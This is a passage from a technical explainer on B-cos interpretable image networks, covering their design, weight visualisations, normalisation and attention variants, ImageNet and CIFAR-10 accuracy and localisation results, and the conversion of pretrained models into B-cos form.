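MaxOut preserves the alignment pressure, because at least one of the two weight vectors must align with the input for the neuron to produce a large output. ReLU does too, but networks with MaxOut were much easier to train. Böhle and colleagues suggest this is because a ReLU unit can get stuck at zero for every input and stop learning. Using more than two units per neuron brought no benefit in their first experiments. MaxOut also makes the comparison with B = 1 meaningful, since a network with B = 1 and no other non-linearity would be a fixed linear map.

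Standard architectures were converted by replacing every convolutional and fully connected layer with its B-cos counterpart, using two units per neuron, and removing all other non-linearities, such as ReLU and max-pooling. Batch normalisation was also removed, and the converted networks were trained from scratch.

The transform takes less computation than a DAU because most of it is an ordinary convolution with weights of length 1. The layer then computes the length of each input patch, divides by it to get the cosines, and rescales the outputs. These extra steps increased training and inference time by up to 60% over baseline models of the same size. Böhle and colleagues expected a better implementation to reduce this overhead considerably. MaxOut adds more computation by doubling the number of weights, so a converted network probably takes more than 60% longer to train and run than the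 original architecture.

### From weights to a coloured picture

Besides the contribution map, B-cos networks allow the weights themselves to be shown as a colour image. This relies on the six-channel colour encoding from the CoDA networks, in which the direction of a pixel's vector of channel values determines its colour.

For a given class, Böhle and colleagues add up the contributions of the six channels at each pixel and keep only the pixels whose total is positive. At each of these pixels, they divide the two weights for each colour by their sum. For example, if the weights for r and 1 − r are 0.06 and 0.02, they become 0.75 and 0.25, and the pixel gets a red value of 0.75. A pixel's opacity is proportional to the length of its weight vector, except that the half per cent of pixels with the longest vectors are all fully opaque.

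All the colours come from W(x). If the picture for "goldfinch" shows a yellow bird, the network's weights at those pixels pointed towards yellow. This makes the pictures more convincing than a heat map laid over a photograph, where the viewer sees the bird whether or not the network used it. The photograph still influences which pixels appear, because the contributions depend on it.

Leaving out the other pixels removes all evidence against the class from the picture, so a viewer cannot work out the logit from it or tell how contested the decision was. But it helps prevent misleading colours. Weights of −0.06 and −0.02 also become 0.75 and 0.25, so without the filter, weights pointing directly away from a colour would appear in that colour. A pixel whose weights are all negative always contributes negatively, so it is left out. A pixel with one negative pair can still be shown if the other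 two pairs outweigh it.

The published pictures show favourable cases. The supplement covers 48 of the classes that the network recognises most confidently, with the three most confident images for each. For some classes, such as great grey owl, centipede and parking meter, the weights concentrate on particular parts of the image. For gondolas and golf carts, they sometimes also highlight the surroundings. Böhle and colleagues consider this expected, because the training did not require the network to use only the object.

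For close decisions, the difference between two classes' contribution maps can be more useful than either map alone. Because the maps are complete, their difference sums exactly to the difference between the two logits. In one example from the paper, the network gives an image 50.27% for "container ship" and 49.73% for "rapeseed", and the difference map shows which regions favour which class. The difference map also includes negative evidence that the coloured pictures leave out.

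### What a larger exponent costs on CIFAR-10

To study the exponent by itself, Böhle and colleagues trained plain networks of nine convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 with seven values of B, all using MaxOut. They also trained one network with B = 2 and no other non-linearity.

| B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 93.5% |
| 1.25 | 93.8% |
| 1.50 | 93.7% |
| 1.75 | 93.7% |
| 2.00 | 93.2% |
| 2.25 | 92.6% |
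| 2.50 | 92.4% |
| 2.00, without MaxOut | 91.5% |

The accuracies quoted for comparison are 91.2% for a ResNet-20 and 93.0% for a ResNet-56. The network without MaxOut shows that B-cos units alone can make a decent classifier. With MaxOut, accuracy hardly changes up to B = 1.75 and then starts to fall. Raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowers accuracy by 1.4 points, which is 140 more misclassified images out of the 10,000 in the test set.

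Localisation scores in the grid pointing game rose clearly with B. The paper plots their distribution without listing averages, so it is hard to tell how much localisation was gained per point of accuracy lost. The coloured pictures also improved. For a horse and a car, the weights barely form a recognisable shape at B = 1 but resemble the object at B = 2.5.

However, these networks differed in more than the exponent. Each value of B had its own layer constant and temperature, with the temperature ranging from 0.001 at B = 1 to 1,000 at B = 2.5. In the CoDA networks, raising the temperature alone improved localisation. The two cases are not equivalent, because the temperatures here partly cancel the larger layer constants, but the experiment does not isolate how much of the gain comes from B itself.

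### Accuracy on ImageNet

Böhle and colleagues converted four standard ImageNet classifiers to B-cos networks. VGG-11 is a plain stack of layers, and ResNet-34 has skip connections. In DenseNet-121, layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers, and InceptionNet runs filters of several sizes side by side.

| Network | Ordinary version | B-cos version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% | +0.6 |
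| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% | −1.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% | −1.1 |
| DenseNet-121, longer B-cos training | 74.4% | 74.4% | 0.0 |
| InceptionNet | 77.3% | 75.4% | −1.9 |

These are small losses for networks without batch normalisation, ReLU or max-pooling. The B-cos maps also extend all the way back to the pixels, unlike the good maps of the CoDA hybrids.

The comparison still somewhat favors the B-cos networks. The ordinary versions were ready-made models from a public library, while the B-cos networks trained for 100 passes through the data with their own recipe. The B-cos DenseNet that closed the gap trained for 200 passes with a more careful learning rate schedule, and the ordinary DenseNet did not get the same training.

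MaxOut also makes the converted networks larger. In a separate test, Böhle and colleagues trained B-cos DenseNets of different widths. The ordinary DenseNet has about 8 million parameters and reached 74.4% accuracy. The full-width B-cos version reached 74.3%, but with about twice as many parameters (15.8 million). Two B-cos versions of about the same size as the original were 1.2 to 1.8 points less accurate. A narrower one with 8.0 million parameters reached 73.2%, and a full-width one without MaxOut, with 7.9 million, reached 72.6%.

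Böhle and colleagues also had to tune the networks by experiment. The constant that scales the layers was ten times larger for VGG than for ResNet and DenseNet, and the temperature ranged from 0.001 for DenseNet to 10 for ResNet. They hoped to set these values automatically in future. They had removed the normalisation layers, which normally do this kind of scaling.

### Localisation and the choice of grids

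Böhle and colleagues ran the grid pointing game on the ImageNet networks with 3 by 3 grids and compared the contribution maps with seven post-hoc explanations. These included Input × Gradient, Grad-CAM, LIME and RISE, the last two of which probe the network with partly hidden copies of the image. The contribution maps beat all seven on each of the four B-cos networks and came close to the maximum score. In their 2023 paper, newer convolutional B-cos networks with standard training averaged between 85.6% and 93.4%.

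They also ran the seven methods on the ordinary versions of the four networks, and none explained an ordinary network better than the contribution maps explained its B-cos counterpart. One of the seven, Input × Gradient, uses the exact linear map of an ordinary ReLU network, apart from the biases. The contribution maps are made in essentially the same way, so their better quality must come from the changes to the network and its training.

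Grad-CAM and LIME often scored well too, but Böhle and colleagues note that both methods' scores varied a lot from grid to grid. LIME also needs many passes through the network, 500 per explanation in these tests. Grad-CAM explains only the last part of the network, which in DenseNet-121 is one layer out of 121.

How far these scores generalise depends on the choice of images. For each network, Böhle and colleagues ranked the correctly classified images of every class by the network's confidence. For each grid, they drew nine classes at random and took the most confidently classified unused image from each. The 500 grids have 4,500 tiles, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes supply 4.5 images each on average. If the images come from the validation set, which has 50 per class, the test uses roughly the top tenth of each class.

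A B-cos network makes a confident prediction when W(x)x is large, which is most likely when the weights align well with the image. The test therefore examines the maps where alignment pressure should have worked best. It provides little information about images that are hard for the network or that it gets wrong, which are the ones people are most likely to want explained.

Random draws from 1,000 classes also produce easy grids. One example in the paper combines a lawn mower, a cab, an Egyptian cat and a jacamar (a tropical bird), so a map can score well on it just by separating very different things. Grids of similar birds would be a harder test of whether the weights pick out what distinguishes one class from another.

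Finally, the ranking depends on the network, so the test images differ between networks. This makes small differences between networks less reliable, but it does not affect comparisons between explanation methods on the same network, which are the strongest part of the evidence.

### Explaining single neurons

The same matrix product can explain neurons inside the network. Böhle and colleagues found the validation images that most strongly activated each of several neurons in the longer-trained DenseNet-121, then displayed the weights for each activation as a coloured picture. Neurons in early layers responded to simple shapes, such as curves in layer 38. A neuron in layer 87 responded to hands, and one in layer 120 to streetcars.

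The researchers examined five neurons in layer 87 that appeared to respond to wheels, faces, snouts, eyes and watermarks. For each neuron, they checked by hand the 100 images that activated it most strongly, and the explanation highlighted the expected feature in all 100. The neurons also responded to these features despite changes in colour, size and pose. Although each neuron has a fixed pattern, the layers below it can respond to many versions of the same object.

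A score of 100 out of 100 means that the neuron's strongest responses all involve wheels. The neuron may still fail to respond to many wheels, and its weaker responses may involve other things. The researchers chose the neurons, named the concepts, and then judged the matches themselves.

The watermark neuron, number 341, is the most interesting of the five because a classifier should not rely on watermarks. Böhle and colleagues found that, in the 500 images that activated it most, it consistently responded to text in the image or printed over it. These images came from only a fraction of the classes, so watermarks carry information about the class, and the network plausibly uses them to classify images. To confirm this, one would need to add or remove watermarks and check whether the predictions change.

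Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, carried out such a test on 20 ordinary ImageNet networks. They added random strings of seven characters to 998 images and measured how well each class output separated the marked images from the originals. Nearly all the networks had outputs sensitive to Chinese characters, and in GoogLeNet as many as 285 of the 1,000 outputs were. The affected classes included "carton", which earlier work had identified, as well as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Latin and Hindi characters and numerals had a weaker effect, mostly on classes where one expects text, such as "web site" and "book jacket".

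Sensitivity to watermarks is therefore a common result of training on ImageNet, and the B-cos design did not cause it. Bykov and colleagues measured an effect on the outputs, but they had to suspect watermarks beforehand. Böhle and colleagues came across the watermarks while looking through neurons, and W(x) showed which part of each image had activated the neuron. In an ordinary network, the most strongly activating images might also have raised the suspicion, but the viewer would have had to guess what those images had in common.

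## B-cos networks with normalisation and attention

The B-cos networks of 2022 had no normalisation layers, so each needed its own hand-tuned scaling. In the extended version of the paper, released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024, Böhle and colleagues put normalisation back without the parts that a dynamic linear map cannot account for. They also built B-cos versions of vision transformers, image classifiers that rely mainly on attention instead of convolutions.

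### The parts of normalisation that break completeness

A normalisation layer subtracts a mean from its inputs and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the numbers in a range where training works well. It then multiplies by a learned factor γ and adds a learned constant β:

Norm(x) = γ · (x − mean) / √variance + β

Normalisation variants differ mainly in which activations they use to compute the mean and variance. Layer normalisation uses the activations of a single image. Batch normalisation uses the activations of one channel at a time across a batch of training images.

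Suppose a layer normalisation receives just two numbers, 8 and 2. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 3. With γ = 2 and β = 0.5, the layer outputs 2.5 and −1.5. A matrix can produce nearly all of this, because the mean is itself a weighted sum of the inputs. Before the layer adds β, the first output is

(2/3) · (8 − 0.5·8 − 0.5·2) = (1/3)·8 − (1/3)·2 = 2

The weights are 1/3 and −1/3. They depend on the input through the standard deviation, which a dynamic linear map allows. Only the 0.5 from β is not part of the linear map.

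Batch normalisation has another bias besides β, which is its stored mean. After training, the network may have to classify one image at a time, so the layer replaces the batch mean with a running average stored during training. If the stored mean is 4, the layer subtracts 4 from every input, so an input of all zeros gives a non-zero output. No matrix W(x) can reproduce this, because a matrix times zero is always zero.

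Böhle and colleagues therefore remove β from every normalisation layer and drop the mean subtraction from batch normalisation. They keep γ and the division, which only rescale the signal. Since γ and the stored variance are fixed after training, their batch normalisation then multiplies each channel by a constant. *B-cos LM* applies the same rule to language models, dropping the biases of layer normalisation and of the attention blocks.

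### Biases that decide the prediction

To measure how much the contribution maps would leave unexplained if the biases were kept, Böhle and colleagues trained B-cos versions of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with different normalisation layers. With biases, each logit is the sum of the contributions W(x)x and a bias term b(x). For every test image, they took the two highest-scoring classes and divided the difference between their bias terms by the difference between their logits. If the logits are 5 and 3 and the bias terms are 1.8 and 0.2, the ratio is 1.6/2 = 0.8, so the contribution maps explain a fifth of the difference between the logits.

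With batch normalisation and instance normalisation (which averages over the positions of one channel in one image), the biases accounted for most of the lead. With layer normalisation, they were not decisive. With position normalisation, which averages over the channels at a single position, they tended to favour the runner-up, so the contributions alone would overstate how clearly the first class won. Böhle and colleagues plot these ratios but do not list their values, and they tested only one small architecture. Still, the results show that the size of the bias term missing from the contributions depends heavily on the type of normalisation, which is a good reason to remove the biases.

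### Recognising a class by ruling out the others

Some networks without bias parameters learned to use part of the input as a substitute. Böhle and colleagues found B-cos networks whose maps highlighted the edges of the image for every photograph and every class. Every image has edges, so a network can use them to add roughly the same amount to every logit.

Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes is given an image of a goldfinch. The top edge of the image adds 12 to every class's output, and the bird subtracts 20 from every class except goldfinch. Goldfinch ends up at 12 and all the others at −8, which is a confident and correct prediction. The map for the goldfinch class is exact and complete, but it assigns 12 to the edge and 0 to the bird.

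Subtracting the average logit makes the evidence visible again. The average here is about −8, and its map has 12 at the edge and almost −20 on the bird. Subtracting this map from the goldfinch map leaves nothing at the edge and almost 20 on the bird. Böhle and colleagues applied this correction to a real network, a B-cos ResNet-18, and got class-specific maps. The corrected map is exact for the difference between a logit and the average logit. That difference determines which class the network predicts, but not the probability it assigns to that class, because networks trained with binary cross-entropy compute each probability from its own logit.

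They traced the problem to binary cross-entropy, which keeps decreasing as the logits of the wrong classes become more negative. The first remedy is to add a fixed constant to each logit, as the earlier B-cos networks already did. For C classes the constant is log(1/(C−1)), so a network output of zero corresponds to a probability of 1/C. With 1,000 classes, an output of zero gives a loss of 6.9 for the correct class and about 0.001 for each wrong one.

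Those small losses add up to 1.0 over the 999 wrong classes, so the network can still lower its loss through negative evidence. This may be why the constant alone was not enough for networks with normalisation layers, especially on ImageNet with its many classes. For those networks, Böhle and colleagues also changed the training target for each wrong class from 0 to 1/C, which the network meets exactly when its output for that class is zero.

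In the goldfinch example, moving the 999 wrong outputs from 0 to −8 lowers the total loss by about 1 when their targets are 0, but raises it by about 7 when their targets are 1/1000. With the new targets, the best weights for a wrong class are at right angles to the input, which gives an output of 0. In the example pictures from the ResNet-18, the highlighted edges disappeared and the maps concentrated on the objects. The network could still use the old strategy, since +12 at the edge and −12 on the bird also sum to 0, but doing so no longer lowers the loss.

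### Attention as a weighted sum

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and passes the tokens through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. Böhle and colleagues could convert this small network, the step that creates the tokens and the final classifier in the same way as their direct counterparts in convolutional networks, but attention and the handling of positions were new.

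An attention layer computes, for each token, a weighted average over all the tokens. Three learned matrices take part. The query matrix Q and the key matrix K determine the weights, and the value matrix V determines what the layer averages. If X holds the tokens, the layer computes

softmax(XᵀQᵀKX) · VX = A(X) · VX = W(X)X

The softmax function turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and A(X) is the resulting table of attention weights. For a given image A(X) is just a matrix, so attention is dynamic linear without any modification. (Strictly, W(X) acts on all the tokens written out as one long list.)

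Suppose two tokens are the single numbers 1 and 2, and Q, K and V all equal 1. The first token's scores are 1·1 = 1 and 1·2 = 2, which softmax turns into the weights 0.27 and 0.73. Its output is 0.27·1 + 0.73·2 = 1.73. The two tokens contribute 0.27 and 1.46, which add up to this output.

Q and K affect only the attention weights, so a token's contribution in the map includes what it passes on through V, but not its effect on where attention goes. In this example, setting the second token to zero lowers the first output to 0.73. The value calculated from the map is 0.27, because the map does not include the shift of attention to the first token.

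Transformers run several attention layers, called heads, in parallel and combine their outputs with a matrix U. Böhle and colleagues turned only U into a B-cos layer. They kept the query, key and value matrices as ordinary linear layers, which is equivalent to setting B = 1. They chose this because it worked best in their experiments, and they suggest that ordinary linear layers may suit the softmax better.

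### An earlier design with less normalisation

Earlier in 2023, *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2023) had taken a stricter view, arguing that alignment pressure requires each layer to have bounded outputs, to reach its maximum only when its weights align with its input, and to pass the size of its output on to the logit. Normalisation violates the last requirement. If a badly aligned layer produces small outputs, the next normalisation layer scales them up again, so the network loses little by being badly aligned.

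To solve this, they applied layer normalisation only to the inputs of the softmax. The values keep their original size, and the biases of layer normalisation affect only the attention weights, so completeness still holds. They also implemented V and U as B-cos layers.

Placing layer normalisation inside the softmax also improved accuracy, especially when few convolutional layers came before the transformer. With the usual placement, attention barely contributed. In one network, the values in the skip connection were about 100,000 times larger than the attention layer's outputs. With layer normalisation inside the softmax and B = 2, the two were of similar size, and the attention maps became much more structured. Networks with B = 1 and B = 2 in the value and output matrices were about equally accurate.

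The journal version nevertheless uses bias-free normalisation throughout, and its maps still localise well. The original argument for alignment pressure no longer fully holds with normalisation, but the pressure evidently remains. This is probably because layers that normalise many units together leave their relative sizes unchanged, so a well-aligned unit still has more influence than a badly aligned one.

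### Positions as a hidden bias

Attention does not depend on the order of the tokens. Without further information, a transformer could not tell a photograph from the same patches shuffled. The usual solution is to add a positional embedding E, a learned list of numbers for each position, to the tokens:

X′ = X + E

The transformer's output is then W(X′)X + W(X′)E. The first term is the sum of the contributions from the image. The second is a bias from the positional embeddings, which the map of the image leaves out. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the explanations of their vision transformers incomplete. They found that the embeddings did not make the transformers less interpretable, and left the design of transformers without such biases to future work.

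That finding about map quality does not show how much of a logit the maps miss. A map can look convincing and point to the right object while the positional term supplies much of the score. This would be easy to check, since the same calculation also produces W(X′)E. Until someone reports the result, the claim that a single linear map summarises the whole network holds for the convolutional B-cos networks but only approximately for these transformers.

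The earlier transformer paper had already avoided the problem, although for another reason. There, Böhle and colleagues worried that B-cos units would have to align with the content and the position of a patch at the same time, and so would tie the two together. They gave each attention head a learned table B with one entry for every pair of positions, and multiplied the attention weights by it:

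A(X) = softmax(scores) × softmax(B)

The table changes the attention weights between tokens but adds nothing to the tokens, so the linear map stays complete. It also gave significantly higher accuracy than additive embeddings in B-cos transformers, but no significant benefit in preliminary experiments with ordinary transformers.

### Accuracy of the convolutional networks

The table shows Böhle and colleagues' ImageNet results for networks trained for 90 epochs (100 for ResNeXt-50). The ordinary versions come from a public software library. The third column gives the accuracy of ordinary networks that the researchers trained without biases in the convolution and normalisation layers.

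| Network | Ordinary | Ordinary without biases | B-cos | Localisation of B-cos maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 70.4% | 69.6% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.4% | 68.7% | 86.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 72.2% | 72.1% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.5% | 75.9% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 70.1% | 76.3% | 91.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 73.4% | 76.6% | 91.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.4% | 73.6% | 92.1% |
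| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 71.4% | 76.6% | 93.4% |
| DenseNet-169 | 75.6% | 74.7% | 75.0% | 91.8% |
| DenseNet-201 | 76.9% | 75.3% | 75.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 91.2% |

The B-cos networks score between 0.2 and 2.0 points lower than the ordinary versions. Most of them no longer use MaxOut, which doubled the number of weights in the 2022 networks. The B-cos ResNet-34 that the researchers released on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, has 21.8 million parameters, the same as an ordinary ResNet-34. It is slightly more accurate than the 2022 version with MaxOut.

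Böhle and colleagues observe that the accuracy losses vanish when the ordinary networks have no biases either. This is about right for seven of the eleven networks. Removing the biases lowers the accuracy of these seven by 0.8 to 2.6 points, and the B-cos versions then score within 0.6 points of the bias-free networks. Much of the accuracy lost by B-cos networks may therefore be due to the requirement of completeness.

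In the other four networks, the B-cos version beats the bias-free one by 2.4 to 6.2 points, but these results are harder to trust. Without biases, the ordinary ResNet-101 is less accurate than the much smaller ResNet-34. More layers should not hurt that much, so the bias-free ResNet-101 probably trained badly, and its 7.3-point drop in accuracy is weak evidence of how much biases help. The researchers' statement that biases bring only minor improvements fits the first seven networks but not these four.

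### Longer training and transformers

The same paper reports networks trained for 600 passes and vision transformers trained for 90. A subscript C marks transformers that begin with four convolutional layers. Böhle and colleagues trained the ordinary transformers themselves, using the same procedure as for the B-cos ones, so the transformer comparison is fairer than the one with library models.

| Network | Passes | Ordinary | B-cos | Difference | Localisation of B-cos maps |
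|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 600 | 80.9% | 79.5% | −1.4 | 86.2% (3×3) |
| ResNet-152 | 600 | 82.3% | 80.2% | −2.1 | 85.3% (3×3) |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 600 | 82.5% | 77.5% | −5.0 | 69.6% (3×3) |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 600 | 84.1% | 79.7% | −4.4 | 81.4% (3×3) |
| ViT-Tiny | 90 | 70.3% | 60.0% | −10.3 | 69.8% (2×2) |
| ViT-Small | 90 | 74.4% | 69.2% | −5.2 | 72.1% (2×2) |
| ViT-Base | 90 | 75.3% | 74.4% | −0.9 | 74.6% (2×2) |
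| ViT-Large | 90 | 75.8% | 75.1% | −0.7 | 74.0% (2×2) |
| ViT_C-Tiny | 90 | 72.6% | 67.3% | −5.3 | 86.8% (2×2) |
| ViT_C-Small | 90 | 75.7% | 74.5% | −1.2 | 87.4% (2×2) |
| ViT_C-Base | 90 | 76.8% | 77.1% | +0.3 | 86.5% (2×2) |
| ViT_C-Large | 90 | 77.9% | 77.8% | −0.1 | 87.3% (2×2) |

The B-cos ResNet-152 passed 80% accuracy, which Böhle and colleagues describe as unprecedented for a model with such detailed built-in explanations. But the ordinary networks benefited even more from the long training, and for ResNet-50 the gap grew from 0.2 to 1.4 points. Among the convolutional networks, ConvNeXt, a more recent design, lost the most accuracy. Böhle and colleagues note that others had carefully tuned the training procedure for the ordinary ConvNeXt, and they expect similar tuning to help the B-cos version, which is plausible but untested in their work.

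Small B-cos transformers lose a lot of accuracy compared with ordinary ones, while large ones lose almost none. Results from the earlier transformer paper suggest that the small ones have too little capacity. In that paper, Böhle and colleagues found that MaxOut, which adds weights, clearly improved the smallest transformers but made no difference to the larger ones. With MaxOut and the table of position weights, their B-cos transformers matched or beat ordinary ones in almost all configurations. These transformers took their input features from frozen, pretrained convolutional networks, and the researchers advise caution about the comparison because transformers are sensitive to training details.

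### Localisation

Böhle and colleagues compare the B-cos maps with Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method that averages the gradient over steps between a blank image and the real one. In the grid pointing game, the B-cos maps of the convolutional B-cos networks with standard training all scored above 85%. Integrated Gradients scored between 42.5% and 63.0% on the same networks, and between 21.1% and 27.4% on their ordinary versions. A random map would score 11% on these 3 by 3 grids.

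Keeping only the strongest 2.5% of pixels in the grid, about 11,300, improved the B-cos scores further. Much of the misplaced evidence therefore consists of many weak contributions. The researchers note that these contributions may correctly describe the network, in which case the game gives an accurate map a lower score. Longer training lowered the scores of ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 by 4 and 6 points.

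The game relies on the network treating each tile roughly as it would treat the image alone. A filter in a convolutional network covers only a small patch, so a different photograph in the neighbouring tile hardly affects most of the network. In a transformer, every token can attend to every other token from the first block onwards, so an unnatural grid affects every layer. To keep the assumption approximately true for transformers, Böhle and colleagues changed the test by moving a window of 224 by 224 pixels across the grid in steps of 112 and applying the transformer to each window.

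A 2 by 2 grid takes 9 such windows and a 3 by 3 grid would take 25, so the test uses the smaller grid to limit computation. Four of the nine windows contain exactly one photograph, so attention cannot mix tiles there. This makes the test easier than running the transformer once on the whole grid. In the earlier transformer paper, the model ran once on each grid, shrunk to the normal input size, and its maps scored 2.47 times as high as those of the best post-hoc method.

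That method was attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of all layers and treats the rest of the network as passing its input on unchanged. Rollout gives one map for all classes, because attention weights are never negative and are not specific to a class. Its shares on the four tiles add up to 1, so it averages exactly 25%, the same as a random map. The factor of 2.47 therefore corresponds to a score of about 62%, and no post-hoc method in that comparison beat chance by a useful margin.

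With the sliding window, the B-cos transformers score between 69.8% and 87.4%. These scores are not comparable with the convolutional networks' scores, because the transformers were tested on a smaller grid, where guessing yields 25%. Integrated Gradients reaches 55% to 58% on the B-cos transformers and about 40% to 42% on ordinary ones.

The four convolutional layers at the start raise localisation by 12 to 17 points and accuracy by up to 7. Böhle and colleagues suggest that without these layers, attention mixes unrelated patches that look alike, such as two patches of plain colour. The maps of these transformers are also less sparse and change less when the image moves diagonally by a few pixels.

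## Converting trained image models into B-cos models

Böhle and colleagues trained their B-cos classifiers from random weights, although public libraries already offered trained weights for the same architectures. Training from scratch is affordable for an ImageNet classifier, but Arya and colleagues point out that it can cost millions of dollars for a large foundation model. Their method, B-cosification, converts a trained ordinary network into a B-cos network and then fine-tunes it, continuing the training from the existing weights.

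### What separates the two kinds of network

Arya and colleagues list six differences between an ordinary network and a B-cos network and choose a setting for the converted network in each case.

| Property | Ordinary network | B-cos network | Converted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour channels per pixel | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Normalised input | yes | no | yes |
| Weights scaled to length 1 | no | yes | no |
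| Activation function | ReLU | none | ReLU |
| Biases | yes | no | no |
| Exponent B | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Removing the biases and raising B change what the network computes, so the network then needs fine-tuning. The other conversion steps leave every prediction unchanged.

### Rewriting the network without changing its output

Ordinary image networks normalise each colour channel s by subtracting the channel's average over a dataset and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives a new value s′. The extra channel 1 − s has the same standard deviation, and its normalised value is always −s′. To make the first layer accept six channels, Arya and colleagues replace each weight w by the pair w/2 and −w/2.

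Suppose a pixel has a red value of 0.8, and the red channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The normalised value is 1.2, and multiplying it by a weight of 0.6 gives 0.72. In the six-channel version, the weights 0.3 and −0.3 multiply the inputs 1.2 and −1.2, and the products also add up to 0.72.

Keeping the normalisation gives the trained weights the same input values as in training, but it brings back a problem that the six-channel encoding had solved. A pixel whose colour equals the dataset average becomes six zeros, so it contributes nothing whatever its weights, like a black pixel in the ordinary encoding. The contributions still sum to the model's output, but they are contributions from the normalised image rather than the original.

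The activation functions can stay because a ReLU is a MaxOut neuron with one of its two weight vectors fixed at zero. Vision transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. It multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with the input and is 0.84 for an input of 1. Arya and colleagues count this factor as part of the dynamic weights.

Scaling a trained network's weights to length 1 would change each unit's output by a different amount, so the converted network skips this step. Its units compute

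wᵀx · |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

which at B = 1 is the ordinary dot product. Arya and colleagues argue that little is lost, since recent B-cos networks contain normalisation layers. If batch normalisation follows a unit, making the weights ten times longer also makes the standard deviation of the outputs ten times larger, and the division cancels the change. The argument covers only layers that a normalisation layer follows, but weights of any length worked consistently well in their experiments.

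The argument that training pushes a unit's weights to align with its inputs is weaker when the weights are not normalised, because the unit can also raise its output by increasing its weight norm. However, a larger norm scales the output by the same factor for all inputs, and the cosine factor still makes the unit respond more strongly to inputs aligned with its weights.

At this point the network is a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases. Its weights can already be drawn as colour images, but these are hard to read because the network has never been trained under alignment pressure.

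### Raising B and removing the biases

Raising B shrinks each unit's output by a factor that depends on the input, which upsets the computation the network had learned.

Arya and colleagues tried several ways of making this change on a ResNet-18, fine-tuning each version on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images). They set B to its final value at the start, raised it gradually, or learned it during training.

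| ResNet-18 | Accuracy | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before conversion | 69.6% | 21.4% |
| B-cos, trained from scratch | 68.5% | 87.4% |
| Fine-tuned with B = 1 | 70.6% | 33.9% |
| Fine-tuned with B = 1.5 | 71.6% | 84.3% |
| Fine-tuned with B = 2 | 71.5% | 87.6% |
| B raised from 1 to 2 over 5 epochs | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| B raised from 1 to 2 over 45 epochs | 71.1% | 88.8% |
| B raised from 1 to 2 over 90 epochs | 70.2% | 88.8% |
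| B learned | 71.8% | 89.4% |

Learning B gave the best result on both measures, but setting B to 2 at the start came close and is much simpler, so Arya and colleagues used that for all other models. It also lets them stop training early, whereas a gradual increase has to finish first. The slowest increase had the lowest accuracy of the versions that reached B = 2, probably because the network had no time left to adapt to the final value.

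The version with B = 1 has no more alignment pressure than an ordinary network, yet it is 1.0 point more accurate than the original. About half of the converted network's 1.9-point gain therefore seems to come from its 90 extra epochs of training.

Arya and colleagues compared deleting the biases at the start with shrinking them gradually through a penalty during fine-tuning. With B = 2 and the biases left in place, the network reached 71.2% accuracy but a localisation score of only 47.2%. Deleting the biases raised the localisation score to 87.6% and accuracy to 71.5%. The strongest of the three gradual penalties did slightly better, with a localisation score of 91.2% and accuracy of 71.6%. They nevertheless chose immediate deletion because it is simpler. It also guarantees completeness, whereas a shrunken bias may not reach zero.

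The figures for immediate deletion are identical to those for B = 2 in the table, so the runs with different values of B evidently had no biases either. The effects of the two changes can therefore be separated. Deleting the biases alone gives a localisation score of 33.9%, raising B alone gives 47.2%, and doing both gives 87.6%. Raising B may have less effect while biases remain because a bias lets a unit produce a large output without its weights aligning with the input.

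### Accuracy after conversion

Arya and colleagues then converted twelve pretrained ImageNet classifiers with the simple recipe. The last column gives the fine-tuning epoch at which each converted network reached the final accuracy of the B-cos network trained from scratch.

| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Caught up at epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 29 |
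| ResNet-50, original weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 46 |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 10 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 18 |
| ViT-Tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 10 |
| ViT-Small | 74.4% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 10 |
| ViT-Base | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 57 |
| ViT-Large | 75.8% | 75.1% | 75.5% | 66 |
| ViT_C-Tiny | 72.6% | 67.3% | 72.3% | 10 |
| ViT_C-Small | 75.7% | 74.5% | 76.0% | 32 |
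| ViT_C-Base | 76.8% | 77.1% | 76.7% | never |
| ViT_C-Large | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | never |

The converted networks beat the ordinary ones in five of the twelve cases, and most of the others lose no more than a point. The exception is the ResNet-50 with newer weights, which come from longer training with more heavily distorted images. It loses 3.6 points. Arya and colleagues conclude that better starting weights help a great deal, and with the newer weights the network caught up at epoch 10 instead of 46. But the newer weights' lead over the older ones shrank from 4.8 points before conversion to 0.8 afterwards.

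On average, the converted networks score 2.5 points higher than B-cos networks trained from scratch. Three small transformers (ViT-Tiny, ViT-Small and ViT_C-Tiny) account for about two thirds of the total gain, and the other nine networks gain about 1 point on average. The gain also depends on the baseline. The baseline B-cos ResNet-50 in the table trained for 90 epochs. Böhle and colleagues trained one from scratch for 600 epochs, and it reached 79.5%, 2.2 points above the best converted ResNet-50.

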